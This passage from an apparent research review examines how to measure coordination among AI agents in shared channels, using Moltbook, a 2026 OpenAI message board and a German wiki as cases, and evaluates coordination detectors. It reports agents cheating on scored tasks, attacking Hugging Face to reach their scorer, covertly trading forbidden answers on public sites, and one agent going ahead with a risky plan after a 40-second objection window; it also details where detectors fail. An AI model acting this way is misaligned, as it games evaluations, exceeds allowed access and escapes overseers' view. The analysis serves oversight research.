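Fitting both models to the same agents and phrases, with a control for how much each agent writes, would show how much their estimates still conflict. Researchers could then shuffle the order of each agent's messages and fit the models again. This would preserve vocabulary and level of activity but remove any influence. If the estimates stayed the same, they would reflect habits of speech. Until somebody does this, neither estimate can replace the adoption curves that experimenters measure directly.

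### Posting regularity as a sign of autonomy

Li tried to separate human-directed accounts from autonomous ones by their timing. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, whereas a person gives instructions at irregular times. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the intervals between posts and divided their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 0 for perfectly regular posts and about 1 for posts at random times. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

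In the first 14 days, 82% of authors posted too seldom to classify. Of the rest, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the others fell in between.

Regular check-ins do not guarantee regular posts, however, because an agent may post at only some of them. If it posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that checks in exactly every four hours and posts at a quarter of its check-ins would score 0.87. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three quarters of them. The change from four-hour to 30-minute check-ins also falls within Li's 14 days. An agent that posted at ten four-hour intervals and then forty 30-minute ones would score 1.17 and count as human-influenced, even if no person intervened.

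Zerhoudi and colleagues provide evidence that accounts with irregular timing can be automated. They measured the timing of posts and comments together for the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of their study. All but one were irregular, with a coefficient of variation of 0.7 or more, yet many acted several times a minute. One performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand.

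Li's main test of the method uses an outage. Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the exposed database, and when it returned on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, though the times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first, as the method would predict.

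But the outage makes timing irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for four days before the outage and seven days after it would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.6 if the gap lasted 68 hours, and just above 1 if it lasted 44 hours. Li describes removing only intervals shorter than one second, so accounts that posted both before and after the outage would tend to look human-influenced whether or not a human influenced them. This would affect many of the accounts that came back first.

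Another of Li's results supports the same conclusion. Using only posts from 3 to 6 February, which excludes most of the gap, Li classified 47.9% of accounts as autonomous. Li attributes this to timer-driven agents resuming before human operators, but that explanation contradicts the conclusion from the first six hours. A simpler explanation is that shorter records without the gap look more regular.

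Li also traced six themes that had attracted media attention, such as claims of consciousness and a religion called Crustafarianism. None began with a clearly autonomous account, but Li could classify the timing of only four of the first authors. Since 84.7% of classifiable accounts were not autonomous, there was about an even chance that none of the four would be autonomous. The themes became rarer after the restart. Li takes this as evidence that people had been sustaining them, though novelty wearing off would have the same effect.

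On average, 91% of messages on these themes were new posts rather than replies. If agents did pick up the themes from one another, measuring cascades by reply trees would miss most of the spread.

### Four accounts that wrote a third of the comments

The clearest sign of coordination in Li's data comes from four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those collected up to 5 February. Almost all of these comments date from 5 February itself. At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Li infers that a single operator ran all four.

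The gap is suggestive of coordination, but quick comments are normal on Moltbook, where half of all first comments arrive within about a minute. Four owners running the same script could also reach the same posts within seconds of one another if each copy worked through the newest posts in order. A fairer test would compare the gaps with those between other fast commenters on the same posts. The date also complicates interpretation because Moltbook shortened the check-in interval on 5 February, which may have increased everyone's activity.

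A check for similar wording would have missed these four accounts. The average similarity between comments by the same account was 0.157 for them and 0.258 for a comparison group, on a scale where 1 means identical. Li notes that this is evidence against a single operator, unless the operator deliberately varied the text.

Depth would not have helped either, because 93.8% of all comments in Li's data were direct replies to posts, so direct comments from these accounts would look like most others. Their reach could not exceed four, however many comments they wrote. The number of messages per agent is far more revealing. De Marzo and colleagues used a related measure, along with repeated text, to find threads flooded by spam. These threads made up 0.8% of posts but held about half of all stored comments.

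Measuring reach requires reliable author names, which Moltbook's data do not always provide. In Li's full collection, 39% of comments had a blank author field, so the number of agents that wrote them is unknown.

### How little an ordinary shape reveals

A typical Moltbook thread is easy to mistake for a coordinated one because it looks much like what an operator would produce by ordering several accounts to endorse a post. If a post gets any comments, the first usually arrives within a minute or so. A few more respond directly to the post, and almost none of the comments get replies. Many of the messages are exact copies.

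A depth of 1 is weak evidence of coordination. In the data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, 85.6% of threads with comments have that depth. If 1% of threads with comments were coordinated and all of those had a depth of 1, only 1.2% of the threads with that depth would be coordinated. Duplication is slightly stronger evidence. If 1% of messages were coordinated and all of those were exact copies, 2.9% of the copies in Holtz's data would be coordinated.

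A deep thread would be more unusual, since even threads with 25 to 99 comments rarely go beyond seven steps. But two agents that keep answering each other can produce a deep thread without any plan, and accounts told to comment directly on a post would never produce one. An alarm for unusual depth on Moltbook would therefore be more likely to catch agents that keep replying to each other than an operation like the one Li describes.

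## Incidents in which agents coordinated or ran on in shared channels

Outsiders can't tell what most Moltbook agents had read before they posted. Two other episodes from 2026 left more revealing records. In July, OpenAI agents organised themselves on a message board, and investigators read the agents' reasoning as well as their posts. In May and June, agents traded answers on a public German wiki, and researchers published a log of the edits. The agents worked together in both cases, so the records show how well reach, duration and a common statistical test reflect actual coordination.

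### The July message board

Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the July board. OpenAI had given the agents computer security tasks. Many of the agents that found the board had received tasks with no valid solution by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. One of them posted a request for help, and others soon started posting too.

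| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | The founding agent posts the first message |
| 3 hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages, not counting files |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 and 11 July | OpenAI launches more sets of agents, and many join |
| 11 July | The rate of messages peaks |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment |
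| End of 13 July | About 1,200 agents have posted more than 70,000 messages and files |

Fifty-two agents joined the founder in the first three hours, but only 23 joined in the next three. Growth should have sped up if each newcomer had attracted others at a steady rate. By then, the board may have reached most of the agents that were looking in the right place. Most of the 1,200 agents it eventually reached came later, as OpenAI launched new ones. The 1,200 were still a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. That share doesn't measure how persuasive the posts were, because agents that never came across the board had no chance to join or ignore it.

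The fall in activity probably also had an outside cause. The agents that stopped on 12 July, including the main coordinators of the board's largest project, came from at least two batches with different starting times, and METR thinks an external process probably ended their runs. The board's apparent duration of five days is the time from the first message to the end of the period that OpenAI allowed the investigators to study. A later set of agents found the board again after 13 July.

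The board's data contain about 1.2 million entries, but the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so counting entries instead of whole messages and files would overstate the traffic about seventeenfold.

### Who read what

The July data come closer to showing who saw which messages than any data available for human cascades. METR searched the transcripts of about 1,300 agents for the sources of 100 randomly chosen messages, and found the exact action that had produced the message in 93 cases. It also matched messages to the agents that had read them, and estimated when each action took place, usually to within a minute.

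These matches still don't yield an adoption curve. METR counted a reading only if the agent reacted meaningfully to the message, and it kept at most the ten most important readings from each stretch of transcript. The data therefore omit messages that agents saw and ignored, so nobody can calculate the probability of adoption per exposure. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and found that it made mistakes, so the more detailed counts are uncertain.

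The transcripts show influence that a log of posts would hide or misattribute. The founder believed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, but its own post had inspired them. A different group had started another board about five hours earlier, without the founder's knowledge. The idea therefore arose independently at least twice, then spread by influence on the larger board.

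Personal mailboxes followed the same pattern. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea because the main list had grown too long. It had apparently not seen the first mailbox. Another agent with the same task left it a message about five hours after that. The first clear case of copying came about three hours later, when an agent inspected another's mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would use "this new convention". By the end of 13 July, the board held 19,504 messages that used mailboxes. As far as METR could tell, the agent that created the earliest mailbox influenced nobody, so an analyst would be wrong to treat that mailbox as the source of a cascade.

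Influence can also prevent an action, which leaves no adoption to count. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan.

### Why almost everyone joined one project

The board's largest project was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were trying to find out how OpenAI would score their tasks. At about 04:40 on 11 July, one agent reported a breakthrough, and a second repeated the result and posted a confirmation. Participation then rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90%.

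The higher figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, some of which took part only briefly. In all, about 700 agents joined the attack, or 58% of the 1,200 that used the board during the period. The two percentages differ partly because some of the 1,200 had stopped before the attack or arrived after its peak. Dividing by every agent that had ever posted would therefore underestimate how readily the agents present at the time took part.

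The jump after a second agent confirmed the result fits complex contagion, in which agents wait for a second source. It could also mean that agents responded to the quality of the evidence and would have joined after one sufficiently detailed post. The two messages came too close together to tell these explanations apart.

Shared motives explain at least some of the near-unanimity. METR had its analysis agents classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives:

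| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or the agents had divided it up | 25 |
| To get their target program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

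METR didn't check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, nearly all the agents had the same goal before they read about the breakthrough, so a message that appealed to one was likely to appeal to the rest. The posts still mattered, because agents learned from them where to look. The agents therefore joined in partly because of the posts and partly because they already shared a goal, and the participation rate alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

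### One coordinator's assignments

About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the founder but a much larger budget arrived and asked for the founder's notes. It then sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others.

An assignment is better evidence of influence than a similar post because it names its recipient and the transcript shows whether the recipient took it up. METR sampled 30 of the 1,200 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to 570 agents.

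The tree of assignments therefore covers much less of the board than the board's total reach suggests. The coordinator joined the board after it was founded, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Tracing everything back to the first message would credit the founder with all 1,200 agents. Tracing assignments credits the coordinator with a large share but misses agents that acted on open posts, as most participants in the attack seem to have done.

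No operator ordered the assignments, so they count as unplanned coordination. An outsider might easily mistake them for directed coordination because they show a chain of command with named owners and deadlines. OpenAI may still have contributed indirectly. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases.

The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. These sometimes worked, but one agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. Silence may mean that the other agents agree or that they haven't read the message yet.

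### The German wiki

In September 2026, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, to trade answers to timed research questions. The collective estimated that the agents posted about 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters revealed it.

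The number of names on the wiki is a poor measure of reach, because on a public wiki one agent can use several names and several agents can choose the same one. About half the names referred to OpenAI, as in "OpenAIResearcher". METR checked names on the July board against transcripts and found that each usually belonged to a single agent, but nobody has published transcripts for the wiki.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline in which agents began posting lists of links on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, and a final burst on a different topic followed on 1 and 2 July. The episode lasted 39 days, but over 70% of the estimated posts were made in the week from 16 June.

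According to Nolan, activity stopped abruptly on 22 June after visits to the wiki from people or organisations linked to OpenAI web addresses, and the collective inferred that OpenAI had shut the agents down. As on the July board, an operator's decision probably determined how long the activity lasted, rather than a loss of interest among the agents.

The wiki's log also covers only part of the agents' activity. Within hours of the first report, an independent researcher found more sites by having his own AI agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) also reports that researchers found several more sites where agents posted messages and shared data. If agents carried information between these sites, a tree built from one wiki would split a single cascade into pieces and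 give each piece a false starting point.

### A test that could not fail

Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, used the published wiki data to test whether different agents edited the same pages close together in time. In this permutation test, an analyst counts the pairs of edits made to the same page by two different agents within a set period, here 24 hours, then shuffles the agents' names among the edits many times and recounts after each shuffle. If the original count is higher than almost all the shuffled counts, different agents edited the same pages close together more often than chance would explain.

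Murtuza's first attempt seemed to find strong evidence of coordination, but one step was circular because the list of pairs already excluded those in which both edits came from the same agent.

For example, suppose agent A edits a page twice in a day, and agents B and C edit it once each. The four edits form six pairs, five of which join different agents. If the analyst discards the A–A pair before shuffling the names, all five remaining pairs join different agents under the true names, for a score of five. Five times out of six, a shuffle assigns both edits in one of those pairs to A, which lowers the score to four. The true score is therefore never lower than a shuffled one, whatever the agents were doing.

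Murtuza noticed the mistake because all 2,286,667 pairs on the list in the wiki data joined different agents. The test had returned a p-value of about 0.0005, which is the smallest value it can produce with 2,000 shuffles (1/2,001), though it looks like strong evidence.

The corrected test lists the pairs without using the names. It covers agents with at least five edits and leaves out eight very busy pages. Of 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6%) joined different agents. This share was significantly lower than in the shuffles, so edits by the same agent clustered together more than chance would predict. The result went in the same direction whether Murtuza required one, three, five or ten edits per agent. Murtuza attributes this to single agents building long pages of links in sessions of several edits.

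Even the corrected test, which included 606 agents, had little chance of detecting coordination. If each agent had made the same number of edits, two edits chosen at random would come from different agents more than 99.8% of the time. Agents that always took turns could raise that figure by less than 0.2 percentage points, whereas a few long editing sessions could lower it a great deal. Murtuza acknowledges that this limits the test's power.

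The shuffles also move names from one page to another, so an agent that keeps to its own page appears clustered even if it edits at random times. The result shows that agents returned to the same pages, but they may still have responded to one another.

### Eight busy pages

The eight pages that Murtuza left out included the wiki's front page, which alone had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents. Including them changes the result considerably:

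| | Without the eight pages | With the eight pages |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 2,647 | 2,655 |
| Pairs of edits within 24 hours | 27,162 | 556,513 |
| Pairs that join different agents | 88.6% | 95.2% |

The eight pages have so much influence because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of edits. A page with 100 edits in a day produces 4,950 pairs, while ten pages with ten edits each produce 450 in total. About 95% of the pairs in the larger sample come from 0.3% of the pages.

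Visitors tend to edit a welcome page or a test page whether or not they are connected, so many of these pairs may reflect a shared response to the wiki's layout. But agents also repeatedly overwrote the front page, and a volunteer moderator restored it at least nine times. Murtuza therefore excluded the busy pages from the analyses based on pairs but kept them in the rest.

A single chat room is in effect one busy page containing all the posts, so excluding it would leave nothing to analyse. An observer of such a channel therefore needs evidence other than closeness in time.

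### What the agents wrote to one another

The text of the edits gives much clearer evidence of coordination than their timing does. Murtuza searched for terms that the agents used to pass on information, such as "relay", "cohort", "timer" and question round numbers. These appeared in 4,320 of the 13,692 revisions analysed, or 31.6%. In one post, an agent told others that an answer was confirmed and urgently asked for a status report for the "next cohort".

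An earlier search for ordinary words such as "message", "reply" and "contact" found only 33 revisions. Murtuza learned the agents' actual vocabulary by reading a sample of posts. A detector built on reasonable guesses about how agents talk would have missed more than 99% of the relay messages.

Each of the 132 relay messages sampled contained at least one of the more distinctive terms. This shows that the search worked as intended, but not that another agent read or used each message. The order of edits offers a little more support for that. About 73% of relay messages came directly after a different agent's edit to the same page within 24 hours, compared with 62% of all revisions. But relay messages may have been more common on busy pages, which would produce the same difference.

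The log also records 62 cases, involving 53 different names, in which an agent recreated a page that the moderator had deleted. Each case links two participants, but one of them is always the moderator, so counting these links as coordination between agents would be a mistake. On average, pages had 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, which Murtuza interprets as a sign that deletion discouraged further activity. For any deletion after 15 June, however, the following week includes the sudden stop on 22 June, which would reduce edits anyway.

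### Meeting in the same place without a plan

The agents had to find the same obscure wiki before they could influence one another there. How they found it is unknown. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, in which case the agents' arrival would be a common response to that training.

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, built a simplified version of the wiki to separate shared habits from influence. Copies of one model take a four-question quiz with made-up answers. For each question, half the copies have the answer in their notes. All can write on a shared wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find another's answer only by guessing the page's exact title. The prompt forbids sharing answers. Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy without the answer found it on another copy's page and then used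 it.

Averaged over five models, this happened in 17% of cases with 2 copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. A larger group helps because more copies may have posted the answer under the title that a given copy tries. In a group of 16, eight copies hold each answer. If each of the eight gave an independent 17% chance of success, the rate would be 77%, about twice the measured average. The measured rate is lower partly because a copy that looks under an unusual title misses all eight, and partly because some models rarely post.

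Tan and colleagues made a better prediction from how often each model, playing in pairs, chose each title, posted answers and used them. They assumed that copies with these habits act independently, and predicted the rate for groups of up to 16 with a median error of 2 percentage points. Up to that size, shared habits were enough to explain how often the copies met, and sharing could grow without any copy changing its behaviour because of others.

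Influence became visible in groups of 32 or more copies, where four of the five models shared answers more often than expected from the pairs. Copies of Gemma 3 27B posted more often after reading a page with many notes, and a separate experiment confirmed that the page was the cause. Copies of Qwen3-8B tended to stop using the wiki after finding only their own note on a page. This seldom happened in larger groups, because other copies had usually written there too.

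The real wiki had search and lists of recent changes, which would have made it easier for agents to meet and shown them more of each other's posts. Influence may therefore have mattered at smaller group sizes there than in the simulation. The experiment shows that an observer who knows how a model behaves in pairs can estimate how much sharing would result from the model's habits alone, then look for influence in any sharing beyond that.

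### Exchanges that run on

Researchers have studied reply loops in team chats in much less detail than the two message boards. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tested six agents on two Discord servers for two weeks. The paper documents eleven failures, including looping that wasted resources. Because people started most of the agents' actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run, the study is weak evidence of how often agents would start such loops if left alone.

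The agents ran on OpenClaw, as Moltbook's agents did, and OpenClaw has one safeguard against such loops. When an agent woke on its 30-minute timer and had nothing to report, it returned a fixed phrase that the software did not post. Without this rule, the four agents on the larger server could have posted up to 192 empty reports a day, each giving the other three something to acknowledge. In the self-exciting model described earlier, suppressing such posts lowers the number of replies a message can draw.

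Many programs lack a comparable limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched the code of agent systems for loops with no guaranteed end. Three patterns made up 47 of its 68 findings: retries after an error, repeated tool calls, and agent conversations with no turn limit. These are faults in code, so they show where endless loops could occur, not how often they do.

Only the third pattern is a runaway exchange. In one example of the first pattern, a program repeatedly asks the model for a plan until it gets one in the right format. If each attempt appeared in a shared channel, the log would contain a long series of messages from a single agent. A limit on retries would stop this, but a limit on turns between agents would not.

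Long exchanges can also change what agents say. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents with different roles, mostly in commercial transactions. In up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting, an agent abandoned its role and began to mirror its partner, typically after seven or more turns. Requiring replies in a fixed structure reduced the rate to 9%. Two agents that sound alike after a long exchange may therefore have become alike during it, even if they began with opposing aims, so an observer should compare their early messages before concluding that they shared a plan.

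Programs that agents leave running can prolong a record further. On the July board, METR found a message that a background program had posted about three and a half hours after the end of its agent's transcript. Some transcripts were incomplete, so the agent may still have been running. But such a program can keep posting after its agent has stopped, and the time of the last message then shows only when the program ended.

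## Detectors tested where the coordinated agents are known

Investigators had to work out afterwards which agents had acted together on the July board and the German wiki. Researchers testing a detector can instead plant their own campaign in real data or a simulation and count how many of its accounts the detector finds.

### Finding accounts that act alike

Most methods for finding coordinated human accounts look for accounts that do the same thing at nearly the same time. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, a test of detectors on the messaging service Telegram, describe two earlier versions. Giglietto and colleagues (2020) looked for groups of pages that posted the same web links within a short time of one another. Pacheco and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to any unexpectedly similar behaviour, such as using the same hashtags or posting almost simultaneously. The general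 procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an action, such as posting a particular link, and a time window, such as an hour.
2. Link two accounts if both take that action within the window, and count how often this happens.
3. Weight the link to allow for how much each account posts.
4. Compare the weight with a null model, which gives the matches to expect from accounts that act separately.
5. Drop the links that chance could explain, and use a clustering algorithm to find groups of accounts with strong links to one another.

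For the third step, Antonakaki and Ioannidis divide the number of matching pairs of messages, c, by the square root of the product of the two accounts' message counts:

w = c / √(n₁n₂).

Two busy accounts that sent 100 and 400 messages, with 20 matches between them, score 0.1, while two quiet accounts that sent ten messages each, with five matches, score 0.5. Without this correction for message volume, large news channels ranked above the planted campaigns, because channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts.

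The fourth step matters because coincidences are common in large groups. A day has 720 two-minute intervals. If one account posts in 36 of them and another in 20, both at random, they will share one interval on average. The chance that they share five or more is only about 0.2%, but 1,000 accounts form almost 500,000 pairs. If all the pairs were this active, about 1,000 of them would share five or more intervals by chance.

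Agents on a shared timer need a different null model. Two agents that wake together every half hour and always post would coincide in 48 intervals a day, whereas a model of random posting predicts about three. A fair comparison would keep each agent's schedule fixed and test whether the pair coincides more often than other pairs on the same timer.

None of the five steps uses the shape of a cascade, so the star and the chain of eight messages would get the same score.

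Di Marco and colleagues examined how much accounts contribute to cascades after a method of this kind has labeled them as coordinated. For the 2019 British election, they used labels from earlier work, which counted users as coordinated if they belonged to a pair whose similarity score was in the top 1%. Some pairs always fall in the top 1%, so this rule would label accounts as coordinated even if none were.

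For each cascade, they counted the ordinary users who retweeted directly from a coordinated account. To get a score, they divided this count by the highest count that the same number of coordinated accounts could have achieved from any positions in the tree. In a star-shaped cascade, a single coordinated account scores 1 if it wrote the first message and 0 if it wrote a reply. Across 4,116 election cascades, high scores occurred mainly in small cascades, and in larger ones the score settled around 0.1.

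They also studied campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states. Here they simulated independent cascades on each retweet network, starting from the campaign's accounts, with p = 0.3 for every link. In most of the Iranian networks and in Ecuador's, the campaign accounts reached more users than an equal number of the most central accounts. In the Russian, Chinese and Thai networks, they generally reached fewer. These simulations measure how well placed the accounts were, not how far their posts spread. Together with the British result, the simulations suggest that a detector looking for unusually influential accounts would find some campaigns and miss others.

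### How a planted campaign changes cascades

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a political campaign on a platform like Twitter. Ten agents promoted a candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents, half of whom were sympathetic to the campaign. All 50 used Llama 3.3 70B, and each simulation ran for 50 rounds.

The researchers tested three levels of coordination, running each three times. At the lowest level, the campaign agents had the same goal but did not know who their teammates were. At the middle level, their prompt named their teammates. At the highest level, they also met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, and a separate agent ranked the five best proposals for everyone to follow.

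| Average | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Messages per cascade | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 | Not compared |
| Depth | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 | Not compared |
| Maximum breadth | 2.71 | 3.08 | 3.24 | Not compared |

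Pairs of agents re-shared the same posts more often, a rise from 0.28 to 0.35. The wording of their own posts was already very similar at the lowest level and hardly changed. Cascades grew by 19%, from 3.84 to 4.56 messages, mostly by becoming broader. An average depth of 0.60 or less means at least 40% of the campaign's posts drew no response.

A size difference of 0.72 messages is too small to classify individual cascades. Suppose cascade sizes followed a branching process with Poisson numbers of responses and these two mean sizes. A rule that flagged cascades of five or more messages would then flag 23% of those from the jointly planned campaign and 21% of those from the least coordinated one, and no other size threshold would separate the two campaigns better. These percentages are only a guide, because the real trees were flatter than such a process would produce.

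All three columns also describe only cascades that campaign agents started, whereas a detector has to separate those from cascades that ordinary agents started.

The overlap in re-shared posts looks more useful, because it was clearly higher among the campaign agents than among ordinary ones. But about 70% of that difference was present when the campaign agents did not know their teammates. Much of it may therefore come from the ten campaign agents following the same instructions, while the ordinary agents had varied personalities and opposing politics. Harmless agents that share a prompt could score just as high.

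Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate nearly as much when they know who their teammates are as when they plan together. That knowledge may not explain the whole effect, because their appendix says the prompt that named the teammates also explicitly told the agents to coordinate.

### Campaigns that reword their posts and slow down

Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted fictional campaigns in real data from 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. A Telegram channel is a one-way feed whose posts other channels can forward. Most campaigns had ten channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that promoted the campaign's claims. A language model wrote all of these posts.

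The researchers tested five detectors. The first two looked for identical text or identical links posted within an hour, and the third looked for channels that posted in the same two-minute intervals more often than expected from their activity. The last two looked for similar posts within six hours, one comparing their words and the other their meaning. The meaning detector used numerical representations that place an English post near its Russian translation.

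The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Campaign | Identical text | Same link | Timing | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
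| Reworded, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, one vague claim a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

An operator with a language model can easily defeat the first three detectors by rewording each post, dropping the link and spreading the posts over a few hours. The meaning detector still found every campaign that posted four claims a day, including those that mixed English and Russian.

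It scored 0.94 on the slowest campaign in the table but was of little practical use there. On average, about 12 of the 195 ordinary channels (6%) ranked above each campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found only one from the campaign.

A campaign of one post a day in which each channel restated the claim in its own style was even harder to detect. The detector caught eight of the campaign's ten channels only by also flagging about 17% of ordinary channels (some 32). It wrongly flagged 29% of channels that collect and relay open-source reports and 27% of channels aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The channels most often wrongly flagged repeated the same agencies or state outlets, so the detector was treating a shared response as coordination.

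### When ordinary accounts are also language models

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then put the campaigns into a simulated version of the same network. Twenty official and state-media channels replayed their real posts, and 100 agents played the other channels. Every agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B, with examples of its channel's past posts to imitate.

None of the detectors worked in the simulation. The meaning detector had ranked a reworded campaign perfectly in the real data, but its score for that campaign fell to about 0.6 in the simulation. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it also had to flag between 62 and 72 of the 120 ordinary ones. The campaign channels published more cover posts than in the real data, which diluted the signal, but the main cause was probably the similarity of ordinary posts. All the agents reacted to the same news in similar language, so even without a campaign, the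 typical agent's coordination score was about 40 times that of the corresponding real channel.

A shared channel of AI agents is probably more like this simulation than like Telegram. A detector validated on human accounts, or on agents planted among them, may therefore fail in such a channel, where an operator most needs it.

The simulation also shows that assuming independent decisions underestimates how often large cascades occur. Without a campaign, four or more channels forwarded the same message in 3.2% of the agents' cascades, compared with 1.1% in the real data and 0.1% in a statistical version of the network where each channel chose independently what to forward. An alarm for large cascades based on the independent version would go off about 30 times as often as intended among these agents, though nobody had coordinated them.

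When ordinary agents could read the reworded campaign's posts, they forwarded them only two to five times per run, but some wrote their own posts restating its claims, 46 in one run and 31 in the other. When they could not read the campaign's posts, they wrote no posts restating its claims. A cascade tree built from forwards would have missed almost all of this spread.

The meaning detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had restated the claims in each run. These channels had adopted the campaign's message without being part of the campaign, and their posts looked much like its members' posts. An operator who blocked every flagged account would have removed many of the agents the campaign had influenced.

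### Following influence through messages, memory and tools

Detectors that run inside an agent system can use more than the agents' posts. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for attacks that start with one agent and spread to others. It monitors four routes: messages, shared memory, tools, and signs of how each agent is running, such as delays and errors.

For every pair of agents and every route, CASPIAN estimates whether one agent's activity helps predict what the other does next, beyond what the other's own past predicts. It combines these estimates into a table of who influences whom. The table's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, measure the strength of its strongest and second-strongest patterns of influence. An alert begins when λ₁ and the ratio λ₂/λ₁ both rise in the same turn, which suggests that influence is growing and no longer follows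 a single pattern.

The system then checks for confirming signals, such as influence spread over several routes or an alert that persists. One confirming signal, as defined, adds no information because it requires the proportional rise in the ratio to exceed the absolute rise, which is true of any increase in a number below 1. For example, a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 is 0.1 in absolute terms but 25% in proportion.

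Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones. These are the results for teams built with AutoGen, a widely used framework, when each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless runs:

| Detector | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording (perplexity) | 13% | 8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, a filter for malicious prompts | 28% | 20% |
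| Language model judging one turn at a time | 41% | 22% |
| BlindGuard, which looks for unusual agents in the message network | 65% | 52% |
| Language model judging the whole record | 71% | Not applicable |
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

Across all four frameworks tested, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks using all four routes and 61% using messages alone. An observer who sees only the chat room would be limited to roughly the lower figure. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a score calculated over a whole run, but the early detections come from live alerts, so the last column may have a different false-alarm rate.

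The test also does not show that CASPIAN can separate influence from a common cause. Venkatesh and colleagues argue that allowing for each agent's past reduces false links from shared prompts and tasks, but this cannot remove false links caused by a new event that reaches the agents at different times. If one server agent reads the faulty monitoring page at 9:00 and another reads it at 9:01, the first agent's post will help predict the second's, even though neither agent read the other's post.

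### Coincident timing and joint behaviour

A different test checks whether a group behaves in a way that its members' individual behavior cannot explain. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents propose numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. Each agent proposed a number without seeing the others' proposals or knowing the size of the group. After each round, the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If all of them adjust in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so agents do better by taking different roles.

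Riedl's first measure uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let V be the group's error in a round and Xₖ the proposal of agent k. The score is

I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

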